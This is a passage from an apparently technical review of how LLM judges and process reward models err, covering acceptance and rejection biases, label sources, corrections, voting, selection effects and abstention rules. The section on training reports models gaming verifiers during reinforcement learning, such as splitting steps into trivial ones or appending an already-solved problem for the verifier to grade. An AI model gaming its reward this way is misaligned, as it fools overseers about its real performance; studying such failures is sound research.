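The sensitivity, *d*′, measures how well the verifier distinguishes true parts from false ones. The criterion, *c*, shows where its cut-off lies. A positive *c* means that the verifier leans against refuting, and a negative *c* means that it leans towards refuting. Verifier A has a *d*′ of 1.80 and a *c* of 1.15, while B has 2.32 and −0.12. So A is worse at telling true parts from false ones and also less inclined to refute. These two faults need different remedies. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out that two models can have different criteria even when their scores separate right from wrong answers equally well.

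*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge that misses more violations can still score higher on common measures. Two judges screened 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% broke a rule. The first caught 76% of the violations and passed 85% of the acceptable responses, while the second caught 57% and passed 92%. The second judge scored higher on accuracy (90% to 85%) and F1, but the first scored higher on balanced accuracy (81% to 75%).

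Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, or equivalently Youden's *J*, which is the sum of the two rates minus 1. If two models' true rates of some behaviour differ by ten points, a judge will on average measure a difference of ten times *J*. This would be 3.8 points with verifier A, whose *J* is 0.38, and 7.5 points with B.

### Judges that approve too much

The affirming bias is well documented. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had each model judge all the feedback. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models as valid or invalid. Most judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Since only about 7.5% was invalid, a judge with exactly those rates would be right 91% of the time, slightly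 less often than a program that approved everything (92.5%).

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency in models judging whether AI agents had completed about 1,300 tasks on websites and desktop computers. The bias persisted across 28 versions of the instructions and grew when the models had to choose between success and failure, with no "partial success" option. On the web tasks, they then caught 36% of failures, down from 47%.

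Their remedy has two steps. The model first describes what a successful attempt should look like, having seen only the task and the opening screenshot, and then judges the attempt against its own description. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Judge | Successes approved, one step | Failures caught, one step | Successes approved, two steps | Failures caught, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
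| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 96 | 34 | 90 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 | 55 | 88 | 76 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | 64 | 87 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 78 | 85 | 87 |

GPT-5 was much less lenient than the weaker models. By the formulas above, the two-step method raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's *d*′ from about 1.7 to 1.9 and lowered its *c* from about 0.7 to 0.2. So it caught more failures mostly because its cut-off was stricter, and partly because its skill improved modestly. Feedback from the two-step judge still raised an agent's success rate on the web tasks from 45% to 54%, while feedback from the one-step judge raised it only to 46%.

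### Judges that reject or hedge too much

Other studies have found the opposite bias, towards rejection. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models judge an assistant's restaurant recommendations, which either met every requirement or violated exactly one. When there was a violation, the evidence always included a customer review that revealed it. The researchers varied the assistant's account of how it had checked its answer. The models caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations whichever version they saw, but they wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones when there was no account and 60% when there was a detailed one. With the detailed account, accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, but *d*′ did not fall.

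False rejection rates varied widely between models. Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 58% to 96%, while those of two Claude Opus models stayed between 22% and 37%. When the reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, about 60% of the reasons given for false rejections mentioned the missing name. Including the name cut the odds of a false rejection by about two-thirds. A fact-checking pipeline that separates passages from their context could create a similar bias.

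*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also reports that models often judge that correct code fails its requirements, and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse. The judges in Jain and colleagues' study also assessed programming work, but they approved too much of it. Bias therefore depends on the task and the instructions as well as the model, so a bias measured in one pipeline may not be the same in another.

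Verifiers can also drift towards the neutral labels. In *Debating Truth*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had one model argue for a claim, another argue against it, and a third, the moderator, decide. On AVeriTeC claims, an untrained moderator based on Llama 3.1 8B answered "conflicting evidence" in 26.2% of cases where another verdict was correct, and "not enough evidence" in 9.4%. When the same model judged alone, the figures were 12.6% and 4.5%. He, Li and colleagues suggest that the moderator avoided contradicting either side.

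In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) found that models made the reverse mistake on the same dataset. Four recent models judged 150 claims that AVeriTeC labels as having conflicting evidence. The models received the passages that human annotators had collected, and their instructions included three worked examples of the "conflicting" label. They still answered "supported" or "refuted" for 21% to 48% of the claims. When the instructions only named the four labels, they did so for 59% to 64%.

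The two results are compatible because they measure opposite errors, and a single judge can make both. In Xu's test, Mistral Small 4 wrongly chose a side on 21% of the claims with conflicting evidence, the lowest rate of any model, but it also reported conflict on 18% of the claims whose evidence pointed one way, the highest rate.

Xu also tested whether the judges had detected the conflict. In a fresh conversation, GPT-5.6 Terra identified substantial evidence on both sides for 29 of the 44 claims where it had wrongly committed to one side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. This suggests that their threshold for committing was often too low. The exact rates are less certain because nobody has independently checked the reliability of the dataset's "conflicting" labels.

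Removing the relevant evidence more directly tests a verifier's tendency to give a definite verdict. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), two models judged 300 claims using only passages collected for other claims. The smaller model still gave a definite verdict on 43 claims and the larger one on 21. Most of these verdicts matched the correct label (27 of 43 and 17 of 21), so the models probably relied partly on information from their training.

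### What the remedies can and cannot do

Developers can move the cut-off at which a verifier refutes or abstains, but this trades one kind of mistake for another and leaves the verifier's sensitivity unchanged. It also works only if the verifier's score differs between right and wrong labels. Xu tested a panel of three older models whose average confidence was 0.93 when they correctly committed and 0.90 when they committed on a conflicting claim. Requiring a confidence of at least 0.90 reduced wrong commitments on conflicting claims from 18.7% to 10.7%, but accuracy on the one-sided claims fell from 78% to 65%. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-Next-80B's average reported confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one, so no cut-off on confidence would have helped much.

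Another approach is to keep the labels and change their weight. The log-odds calculation in the earlier section weighted "supported" and "refuted" equally, but a biased verifier's labels differ in strength. When A labels a part "supported", the log-odds that the part is true rise by only ln(0.98/0.60) ≈ 0.5, because A gives most false parts the same label. When A labels a part "refuted", the log-odds fall by ln(0.40/0.02) ≈ 3.0. For B, the rise is 2.1 and the fall is 1.8.

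The combiner also needs the right base rate, known as the prior. If 80% of parts are true, a part that A supports has an 87% chance of being true. If only half are true, the chance is 62%. Correcting for the prior accounts for this difference, but it requires knowing the base rate, which can change quickly with the topic.

If the goal is to estimate a rate, such as the share of true statements in a model's answers, the Rogan–Gladen correction can remove the bias. Let *θ* be the true share, *q*₁ the share of true parts the verifier passes and *q*₀ the share of false parts it catches. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, the share *p* that it labels "supported" combines correctly passed true parts and missed false ones:

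*p* = *q*₁*θ* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − *θ*)

Solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

In the earlier example, A labels 90.4% of parts "supported" and B labels 70%. The formula corrects both figures to the true 80%. It could therefore correct an average over many answers, such as FActScore's, but it can't correct an individual verdict because it can't identify which of A's "supported" labels are wrong.

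Whether a judge's errors raise or lower the measured score depends on the true share of correct answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Its raw score is too high when the true share is below 75% and too low when the true share is above 75%.

The denominator of the formula is Youden's *J*, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when *J* is small. With A, an error of two points in *p* becomes an error of more than five in the estimate. The two accuracy rates also need enough labelled examples. In the catalogue study, one dataset had only three labelled examples of items outside the catalogue, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero. The correction fails completely if the judge never flags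 anything, because no formula can recover missed defects from a count of zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored AI agents in commercial use and flagged nothing in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

Jain and colleagues extended the idea by estimating the error rates of all 14 judges together. The largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback was 1.2 percentage points after calibration on human labels for five models' feedback, compared with 15.8 without any human labels. The method assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it judges.

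Training can change the verifier itself. He and colleagues trained their moderator first on debates it had judged correctly and then on its mistakes, paired with corrected verdicts. False "conflicting" verdicts fell from 26.2% to 1.5%, and accuracy with retrieved evidence rose from 53.4% to 72.0%. But accuracy without any evidence rose about as much, from 46.0% to 65.0%. In this test set, "refuted" is the correct verdict for 305 of the 500 claims, so always giving that answer would score 61%. Much of what the moderator learned may therefore have been how common each verdict is in the dataset.

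The mix of training examples matters for the same reason. When Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B only on the placeholder examples described earlier, it recognised 1.1% of the human-confirmed cases. When they trained it on a mixture that included related but insufficient passages, it recognised 90%, and its F1 score on refuted claims rose from 0.53 to 0.78.

Finally, several models can vote. This helps only if their errors differ, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within panels of Qwen3 judges. Even when errors are independent, voting may not help. If three verifiers with A's error rates vote, the majority catches 35% of false parts, compared with 40% for one verifier alone. A majority vote strengthens whichever answer is already more likely, so it makes A's bias worse on false parts. With B's rates, voting raises the share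 of false parts caught from 90% to 97% and the share of true parts passed from 85% to 94%.

A lower voting threshold can offset a shared bias. In Jain and colleagues' study, a simple majority of the 14 judges caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback when at least four judges objected caught 30.9% and still passed 95.5% of the valid feedback. But no judge objected to any of about a quarter of the invalid items, so a voting rule could catch those only by rejecting everything.

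### Fitting the bias to the aggregation rule

A verifier with no bias isn't always the best one for a pipeline. Suppose B's sensitivity stays at 2.32 while a developer moves its cut-off. The table shows what happens to four-part claims under "and", assuming that levels of suspicion follow normal distributions with equal spread:

| Cut-off | True parts passed | False parts caught | True claims accepted | Claims with one false part accepted |
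|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's original setting | 85% | 90% | 52% | 6% |
| Neutral (*c* = 0) | 88% | 88% | 59% | 8% |
| More lenient | 95% | 75% | 82% | 22% |

If the two kinds of claim are equally common and the two mistakes equally bad, the lenient setting is the best available. It gives the right verdict 80% of the time, compared with 75% for the neutral one. Leaning somewhat towards passing parts offsets the strictness of requiring every part to pass. The more parts a claim has, the more lenient the verifier should be. With ten parts, the best setting passes about 98% of true parts and catches only about 63% of false ones.

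The calculation reverses when a claim's parts are joined by "or". If half the claims have four false parts and half have exactly one true part, the verifier's best setting catches 95% of false parts but passes only 75% of true ones.

Collot and colleagues recommend choosing the cut-off that maximises *J*, which in this model is the neutral one. That suits their purpose, which is to compare rates across models, and would also suit a pipeline that reports a corrected average, but it would be a poor choice for either logical rule.

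The relative harm of the two mistakes can also reverse the choice. If accepting a false claim is five times as harmful as rejecting a true one, the best setting for the four-part "and" passes about 81% of true parts and catches about 93% of false ones, which is stricter than B's original setting. Chen and colleagues make a similar calculation for their judges. Showing the judges the detailed account prevented about 7 missed errors per 1,000 recommendations but caused 105 more false rejections, so it would be worthwhile only if a missed error did about 15 times as much harm as a false rejection.

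## Errors in the checking of step-by-step reasoning

False acceptance and false rejection also trade off when a pipeline checks a solution to a math or logic problem, where one bad step can invalidate everything after it. The usual verifier is a process reward model, a language model trained to score each step. An outcome reward model instead gives the whole solution a single score. AI developers use the step scores to pick the best of several solutions, or as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce more of whatever scores well.

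A process reward model learns from labelled steps, so errors can come from its training labels as well as from its own judgements. The labels come from people, sampled continuations, another model or a formal proof checker, and each source produces different kinds of errors.

### Human labels and the fate of "neutral"

For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions from a version of GPT-4. Researchers still train verifiers on the resulting dataset, PRM800K. Labellers could mark a step positive, negative or neutral. The paper describes "neutral" as a label for ambiguity, such as a step that is subtly misleading, and explains that it let the researchers decide later how to treat such steps. But the labelling instructions defined a neutral step as one that is correct and reasonable without advancing the solution,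 so the label didn't really mean "don't know". Labellers came closest to abstaining when they could not complete the task for a step, and the researchers left those steps out of the training data.

The postponed decision about whether to count neutral steps as positive or negative made little difference. When the trained model chose among 1,860 solutions to each problem, it chose a correct one 78.2% of the time with neutral steps counted as positive and 77.4% with them counted as negative. Lightman and colleagues counted them as positive from then on. Many later datasets have only two labels.

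Human labels contain errors too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an estimate that about 20% of PRM800K's labels are wrong. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took more care in building *ProcessBench*, a test set of 3,400 solutions. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematics looked for the earliest error in each solution, and the researchers kept a solution only if three of at most five annotators agreed. They discarded about 30% of solutions. Even among the flawed olympiad-level solutions they kept from Omni-MATH, the first three annotators had all agreed on only 48%. The discarded solutions are presumably harder to judge, so scores on ProcessBench may overstate how accurate verifiers are.

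Datasets also differ in how they treat the steps that follow an error. If a solution miscalculates *x* and then does valid algebra with the wrong value, the later steps could be labelled correct because the algebra is valid, or incorrect because they rely on the wrong value. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first error, and ProcessBench tests only whether a verifier can locate that error. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test set built on recent olympiad problems, counts every step derived from a mistake as incorrect. A verifier that learned one convention can therefore score worse on a dataset that uses another.

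### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labelling is expensive, so many researchers use Monte Carlo estimation instead. A language model completes the solution several times, often eight, starting from the step being labelled. Researchers then either score the step by the share of completions that reach the known answer (a "soft" label) or count it as correct if at least one does (a "hard" label).

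Labeling a step "correct" when at least one of eight completions reaches the right answer measures the chance of finishing successfully, which is different from whether the step is sound. Suppose a step is sound but the problem is so hard that each completion succeeds only 10% of the time. If the completions are independent, all eight fail with probability 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, and the sound step is labeled "wrong". Now suppose a step contains an error, but 10% of completions repair it. At least one of the eight then succeeds with probability 0.57, and the flawed step is labeled "correct". The method can't distinguish these two steps because both have the same chance of leading to the right answer.

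Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels from seven Qwen models with the human labels in PRM800K. The models' labels matched the human labels on only 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. Larger models did not produce better labels. A 32-billion-parameter model matched on 63.1% of steps, compared with 65.5% for a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. Stronger models fail less often after a sound step, but they also recover more often after a wrong one.

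*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared sampled labels with those in ProcessBench and found that some placed the first error too early and others too late. Labels that placed it too early were concentrated on questions that the sampling model seldom solved. With a strong Qwen model, labels that placed it too late were concentrated on questions that the model usually solved. On those easier questions, the labels were often only a step or two off.

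The remedy softens the labels near the detected error. For steps up to two places before it, the label becomes the success rate of completions from that step divided by the model's success rate on the whole question, capped at 1. If a model solves a question half the time from scratch and 40% of the time from a given step, that step is labeled 0.8 instead of 1. With this and related changes, a verifier's F1 score on ProcessBench rose from 19.9 to 59.1. This score is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions whose first error the verifier locates and the share of correct solutions it passes, so a verifier that passes everything scores 0.

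Xie and colleagues dealt with repaired mistakes more directly, by having a language model read each successful completion. If a later step had explicitly corrected the step being labelled, the completion no longer counted in that step's favour. With the larger of two judge models, agreement with human labels rose to between 67% and 71%. They then trained the verifier in rounds, replacing a label with the verifier's own score whenever the two differed widely. The ProcessBench score rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 with the corrected ones and 57.4 after the extra rounds. But the final verifier picked a right answer from eight solutions 75.9% of the time, about the same as taking the most common answer (75.8%).

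### Model judges and filtering by agreement

A language model can also judge each step directly. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared the sources by training verifiers from similar starting models on different labels:

| Source of labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Right answers when choosing among eight |
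|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Training on the human labels gave by far the best error detection, with less than a third of the data. On the hardest problems, the verifier trained on sampled labels located 12% of the errors and passed 54% of the correct solutions. The verifier trained on the judge's labels located 22% and passed 95%, so it tended to judge solutions correct.

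The sources rank in the opposite order in the last column, though the differences are small. A test that scores only final answers gives credit for right answers reached by bad reasoning. Zheng and colleagues found flawed steps in 3.5% of the solutions with right answers to grade-school problems and in 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH problems. A verifier that correctly rejects such a solution may lose a point on the test. None of the three verifiers did better than choosing the most common of the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time.

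The researchers then kept only the solutions, about 40%, for which the sampled labels and the judge agreed on where the first error was. A verifier trained on these did far better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the sampled labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

If two methods make independent errors, and one labels 65% of steps correctly and the other 80%, both are right on 52% of steps and both are wrong on 7%. Filtering for steps where the methods agree keeps 59% of them, and 88% of the kept labels are right. The other 12% are errors that both methods made, which the filter can't detect.

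This kind of filtering applies abstention to training data, since the verifier gets no label where the two sources conflict. The results suggest that discarding most of the labels did little harm, since the smaller set matched the judge's full set. They are weaker evidence that removing wrong labels helped, because the filter also added information from the judge to the sampled labels. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained their released verifiers on a larger filtered set of 1.5 million solutions, and these scored 73.5 (with 7 billion parameters) and 78.3 (with 72 billion).

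They also tested how many of the eight completions should have to succeed for a step to count as correct. Requiring more than one made the verifiers worse, so it was best to call a step wrong only if all eight failed. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) seems to conflict with this, reporting that "correct" steps with very few successful completions act like flipped labels and harm training. Both findings can hold if these steps are a mixture of sound and unsound ones. Leaving them out would then avoid the new errors that relabelling them all as wrong would create.

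*ScalePRM* (2025) had a single model check each solution many times and built step labels from the agreement among the checks, without using reference answers. A verifier trained on these labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 66.4 for one trained on labels that relied on reference answers.

### Labels from a formal proof checker

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks whether each line of a formal proof follows by strict logical rules. Its labels are very reliable when it accepts a line, but not when it rejects one.

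In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write proofs in which each sentence came with a matching line of Lean code. They ran the code in Lean and labelled the steps before the first failure "correct" and the failing step and all later ones "incorrect". A line can fail because of a coding problem even when the mathematics is right, so they used another model call to classify the failure from its error message.

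Claude Opus 5 then audited 99 of the proofs without seeing their labels. It disputed only one of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Most of the disagreement came from failures classed as problems with the code, where Claude judged 103 of 120 rejected steps to be sound. The researchers therefore discarded every proof whose first failure was of this kind. In the two largest remaining categories, Claude still judged 26 of 60 rejected steps to be sound, so the final dataset probably still contains many false rejections.

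Differing definitions of "false" cause a further problem, similar to the confusion between "refuted" and "unverified" in fact-checking. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) compared Lean's verdicts with the labels in a set of logic puzzles. The verdicts matched 99.0% of the "true" labels but only 36.6% of the "false" ones. In the puzzles, a statement is labeled false when it doesn't follow from the premises, while Lean requires a proof that the statement is false.

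*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) points out that an accepted step is locally sound even if the whole proof fails, so a model can collect "correct" labels without getting closer to a proof. Lean also checks the formal statement, which may not match the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five formal benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

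Getting step labels from Lean takes care. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) tried having a model write a complete Lean proof after its ordinary reasoning. The model earned the reward on only 13.8% of attempts on one test set and 4.4% on another. The proofs that passed were often a single automated command, which gives no information about individual steps.

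### From step scores to a solution score

To compare solutions, a system has to combine the step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, treating the product as the probability that every step is correct. Other systems take the lowest score or the last one. These are the results for a ten-step solution with invented scores:

| Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
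| All 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| One middle step at 0.2, the rest 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Two middle steps at 0.5, the rest 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| The last step at 0.2, the rest 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If the low score in the second row was wrongly given to a sound step, the product and the minimum both lower the solution's score sharply, while the last-step rule is unaffected. If a flawed step wrongly receives 0.95, the solution scores like the first row under every rule. No rule for combining the scores can reveal an error that the verifier missed, unless a later score reflects it.

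The product also gives longer solutions lower scores. A 20-step solution with every step at 0.95 scores 0.36, while a five-step solution with four steps at 0.95 and one at 0.5 scores 0.41. In Lightman and colleagues' tests, using the minimum instead of the product changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The method of combining step scores matters more for verifiers trained on sampled continuations, because each score already estimates the chance of reaching the right answer. If that chance is 0.6 at every one of ten steps, the solution should score 0.6, but multiplying the scores gives 0.006. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that the last step's score worked best for these verifiers, while the product and minimum worked better for verifiers trained on labels from people or a model judge. They also found that several published verifiers gave their lowest score to the final step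 in more than 40% of solutions. Using the minimum score therefore often amounts to grading the answer, even though the system appears to check the reasoning.

### Why selection magnifies false acceptance

Suppose a model writes 100 candidate solutions, ten of which are right, and a verifier accepts 90% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones. The verifier then accepts nine of the ten right solutions and nine of the 90 wrong ones, so half of what it accepts is wrong.

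In general, if a share *π* of candidates is right, and the verifier accepts a share *a* of the right ones and *b* of the wrong ones, the share of accepted candidates that are right is

*πa* / (*πa* + (1 − *π*)*b*)

The table shows what happens when the verifier stops making one kind of mistake or makes the other kind less often:

| Share of candidates that are right | *a* = 90%, *b* = 10% | *a* = 100%, *b* = 10% | *a* = 90%, *b* = 1% |
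|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 91% | 99% |
| 10% | 50% | 53% | 91% |
| 1% | 8% | 9% | 48% |

Eliminating false rejections barely helps, because the pipeline needs only one correct solution and can still succeed after losing some. Reducing false acceptances helps a great deal, especially on hard problems, where correct solutions are rare. The reverse is true when every one of many parts must pass, because false rejections then cause most of the harm.

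Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested verifiers on olympiad proofs that people had graded. A verifier trained on PRM800K accepted about 79% of the proofs, although only 30% were correct, so at most about 38% of the proofs it accepted were correct. When it chose from 16 proofs, its choice was correct 33.2% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. A verifier of the same size trained on the Lean-based labels reached 35.9%, still a modest gain.

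Many systems pick the candidate with the highest score instead of accepting or rejecting each one. Generating more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is right, but also that a wrong one gets a high score. Suppose 10% of candidates are right, and the verifier gives its top score to 20% of right candidates and 2% of wrong ones. With 100 candidates, at least one gets the top score about 98% of the time. But only about 53% of top-scoring candidates are right, so accuracy levels off there as the system generates more. If only 1% of candidates are right, it levels off near 9%.

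This limit depends on how many wrong solutions receive the very highest scores, so the verifier's average accuracy is a poor guide to it. Gupta and Joshi report a similar theoretical result and warn that tests using few candidates can't predict the limit. In Lightman and colleagues' experiment, the outcome reward model got slightly worse on the easiest problems as the number of candidates grew, while the process reward model did not. This suggests that larger samples contained more wrong solutions that the outcome reward model mistakenly scored highly.

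Stronger models can also write wrong solutions that are harder for a verifier to catch. In one case that Gupta and Joshi describe, a verifier caught 68% of a weaker model's wrong solutions but only 17% of a stronger model's. At 17%, even if half the solutions were correct and the verifier accepted all of those, only 55% of the solutions it accepted would be correct. The verifier also rejected 49.0% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

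### How well current models find the errors

When ProcessBench appeared, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested newer models in October 2026. The figures for Hard2Verify are balanced accuracies on whole solutions:

| Verifier | ProcessBench F1 | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 74.3 | 37.1 |
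| Qwen3-4B trained on PRM800K | 83.0 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on Lean-based labels | 74.9 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 85.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 86.0 |

On ProcessBench, a small model trained on human labels comes within two points of Claude Fable 5.1, and all the models in the table score below the 2024 figure for o1-mini. Frontier models are unlikely to have become worse at checking mathematics, so differences in instructions and in what counts as an error probably explain the lower scores. ProcessBench therefore no longer separates strong verifiers well, but Hard2Verify does, with a gap of 23 points between the same two models.

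The frontier models also share errors. On LeanPRM's own test of 200 proofs, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol all mislabelled the same 26. If the models made mistakes independently at their individual error rates, the expected number of proofs mislabelled by all four would be less than one. The models may have a common weakness, or some of the test labels may be wrong. The audit of the training labels makes the second explanation plausible.

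A verifier's accuracy also depends on what it reads. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, found that a verifier placed the first error at the wrong step in 37.6% of cases when it saw only the steps so far, and in 15.7% when it could also see the later ones. Much of the improvement came from exploratory steps that look mistaken until the solution returns to them. Cases where the verifier found the first error but then judged later steps inconsistently fell from 45.1% to 35.5% when it also read its own labels for earlier steps. Reading its own labels carries the risk of drift described earlier.

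### Which mistakes do more harm in training

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) examines whether reinforcement learning collapses when a verifier's errors exceed some level. The standard analysis, as Gupta and Joshi describe it, uses Youden's *J*, which here equals the average reward for a right answer minus the average reward for a wrong one. If errors are random, the speed of learning should be proportional to *J*, so learning should stop when *J* is zero and go backwards when it is negative. By this measure, false acceptances and false rejections are equally harmful.

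Experiments suggest that false acceptances are slightly worse than false rejections even when the errors are random. Gupta and Joshi report a code-writing study in which a perfect verifier led to a final score of 20.8. With *J* held at 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) has less clear results. It varied both error rates from 5% to 50%, which allows ten comparisons between a pair of rates and the same pair swapped. The setting with more false acceptances had a lower peak reward in six comparisons, a higher one in three and an equal one in the other. The differences were small, nearly all the results came from single runs, and the paper warns against concluding from them that either kind of error is generally preferable.

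False acceptances do much more damage than false rejections when a model can learn to trigger them. In an arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the verifier wrongly rewarded any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. By contrast, another model reached 72.0% accuracy when the rewards for 40% of questions were randomly flipped, compared with 75.9% without errors. A model can't exploit random errors, but training reinforces a predictable false acceptance each time the model finds it. A false rejection mostly withholds a deserved reward.

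Step scores give a model more ways to raise its reward without reasoning better. In the ScalePRM experiments, one reward included the average step score, and the model learned to split simple operations into many trivial steps, which raised the share of correct ones. When another version divided the reward by the number of steps, the model put its whole solution into one step to get a perfect score. Without limits on the format, a model also learned to append an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The verifier graded that problem instead and gave it full marks, while accuracy on the real problems fell to nearly zero.

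### Step verifiers that may abstain

Some recent step verifiers again include a middle option. *PRISM* (2026) prompts a model to label each step +1, 0 or −1, and to give −1 to any step that depends on a wrong one. The effect of a 0 depends on how a system combines the labels. If it averages them, a 0 on a sound step lowers the score half as much as a −1 would, the same ratio as in the earlier log-odds calculation. If it treated them as probabilities and multiplied them, a single 0 would make the solution's score 0.

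*HumblePRM* (2026) applies the idea to models that answer questions about images. It argues that earlier process reward models treat uncertainty about an image as an error, which teaches a model to commit to an answer even when the image is ambiguous. A model can describe such an image accurately and still draw an unjustifiably confident conclusion. Checking for false descriptions would miss this overconfidence, and comparing the conclusion with the right answer would too, because an ambiguous image has no right answer. HumblePRM therefore rewards a model for abstaining at the step where the evidence is no longer sufficient.

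## When a part should be left undecided, and what to pass on

A verifier that may abstain needs a rule for when to do so. Decision theory provides one if someone can assign a number to the harm from a wrong answer and to the harm from no answer. In a pipeline, both depend on how later stages use the label. The verifier also has to output its uncertainty in some form, such as a blank, a probability or a list of possible answers.

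### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and an abstention costs *c*. If the verifier's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving that answer costs 1 − *p* on average. The verifier should therefore answer when 1 − *p* is no more than *c*, or

*p* ≥ 1 − *c*

This is Chow's rule. If the penalty for abstaining is 0.2, the verifier should answer only when it is at least 80% confident.

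Under this rule, when only two answers are possible, a verifier should never abstain if the penalty for abstaining is at least half the penalty for an error. This is because the more likely answer has at least an even chance of being right, as on Forney's two-valued channels.

The two kinds of error often differ in cost. Let *p* now be the probability that a part is true, and suppose that false support costs 5, false refutation costs 1 and abstention costs 0.5. Supporting the part costs 5(1 − *p*) on average, and refuting it costs *p*:

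| Probability that the part is true | Cost of supporting | Cost of refuting | Cost of abstaining | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.5 | Support |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.5 | Abstain |
| 0.60 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.5 | Abstain |
| 0.40 | 3.00 | 0.40 | 0.5 | Refute |

The verifier should support the part when *p* is at least 0.9, refute it when *p* is at most 0.5, and abstain in between. In general, the cut-offs are 1 − *c*/*S* for support and *c*/*R* for refutation, where *c*, *S* and *R* are the penalties for abstaining, false support and false refutation. With a refutation cut-off of 0.5, the verifier refutes a part that is as likely to be true as false. That may be acceptable if a refutation only delays a post until someone checks it, but not if the system publishes the verdict.

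The gap between the cut-offs closes when the penalty for abstaining is more than about 0.83. The verifier then always answers, and supports a part only if the odds that it is true are better than 5 to 1. *Knowing When Not to Answer* proves this two-label rule for any pair of error penalties. It also sets the penalty for abstaining to zero, which, taken literally, moves the cut-offs to 1 and 0, so the system should answer only when it is certain. The rule is useful only if the penalty for abstaining is above zero.

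Abstaining incurs no loss when "unverified" is the correct label. If there is a 10% chance that the evidence settles nothing, the average loss from abstaining in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.45. The verifier then needs a 91% chance that the evidence supports the part before labeling it "supported", and a 55% chance that the evidence refutes it before labeling it "refuted".

### Different thresholds for different parts

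In a pipeline, a wrong label does harm mainly by changing the final verdict, so its cost depends on how likely it is to do that. Suppose a wrong verdict costs 1, and a verifier that abstains sends the part to a person, who labels it correctly at a cost of 0.1. If a label decides the verdict with probability *d*, the verifier should give it when

*p* ≥ 1 − 0.1/*d*

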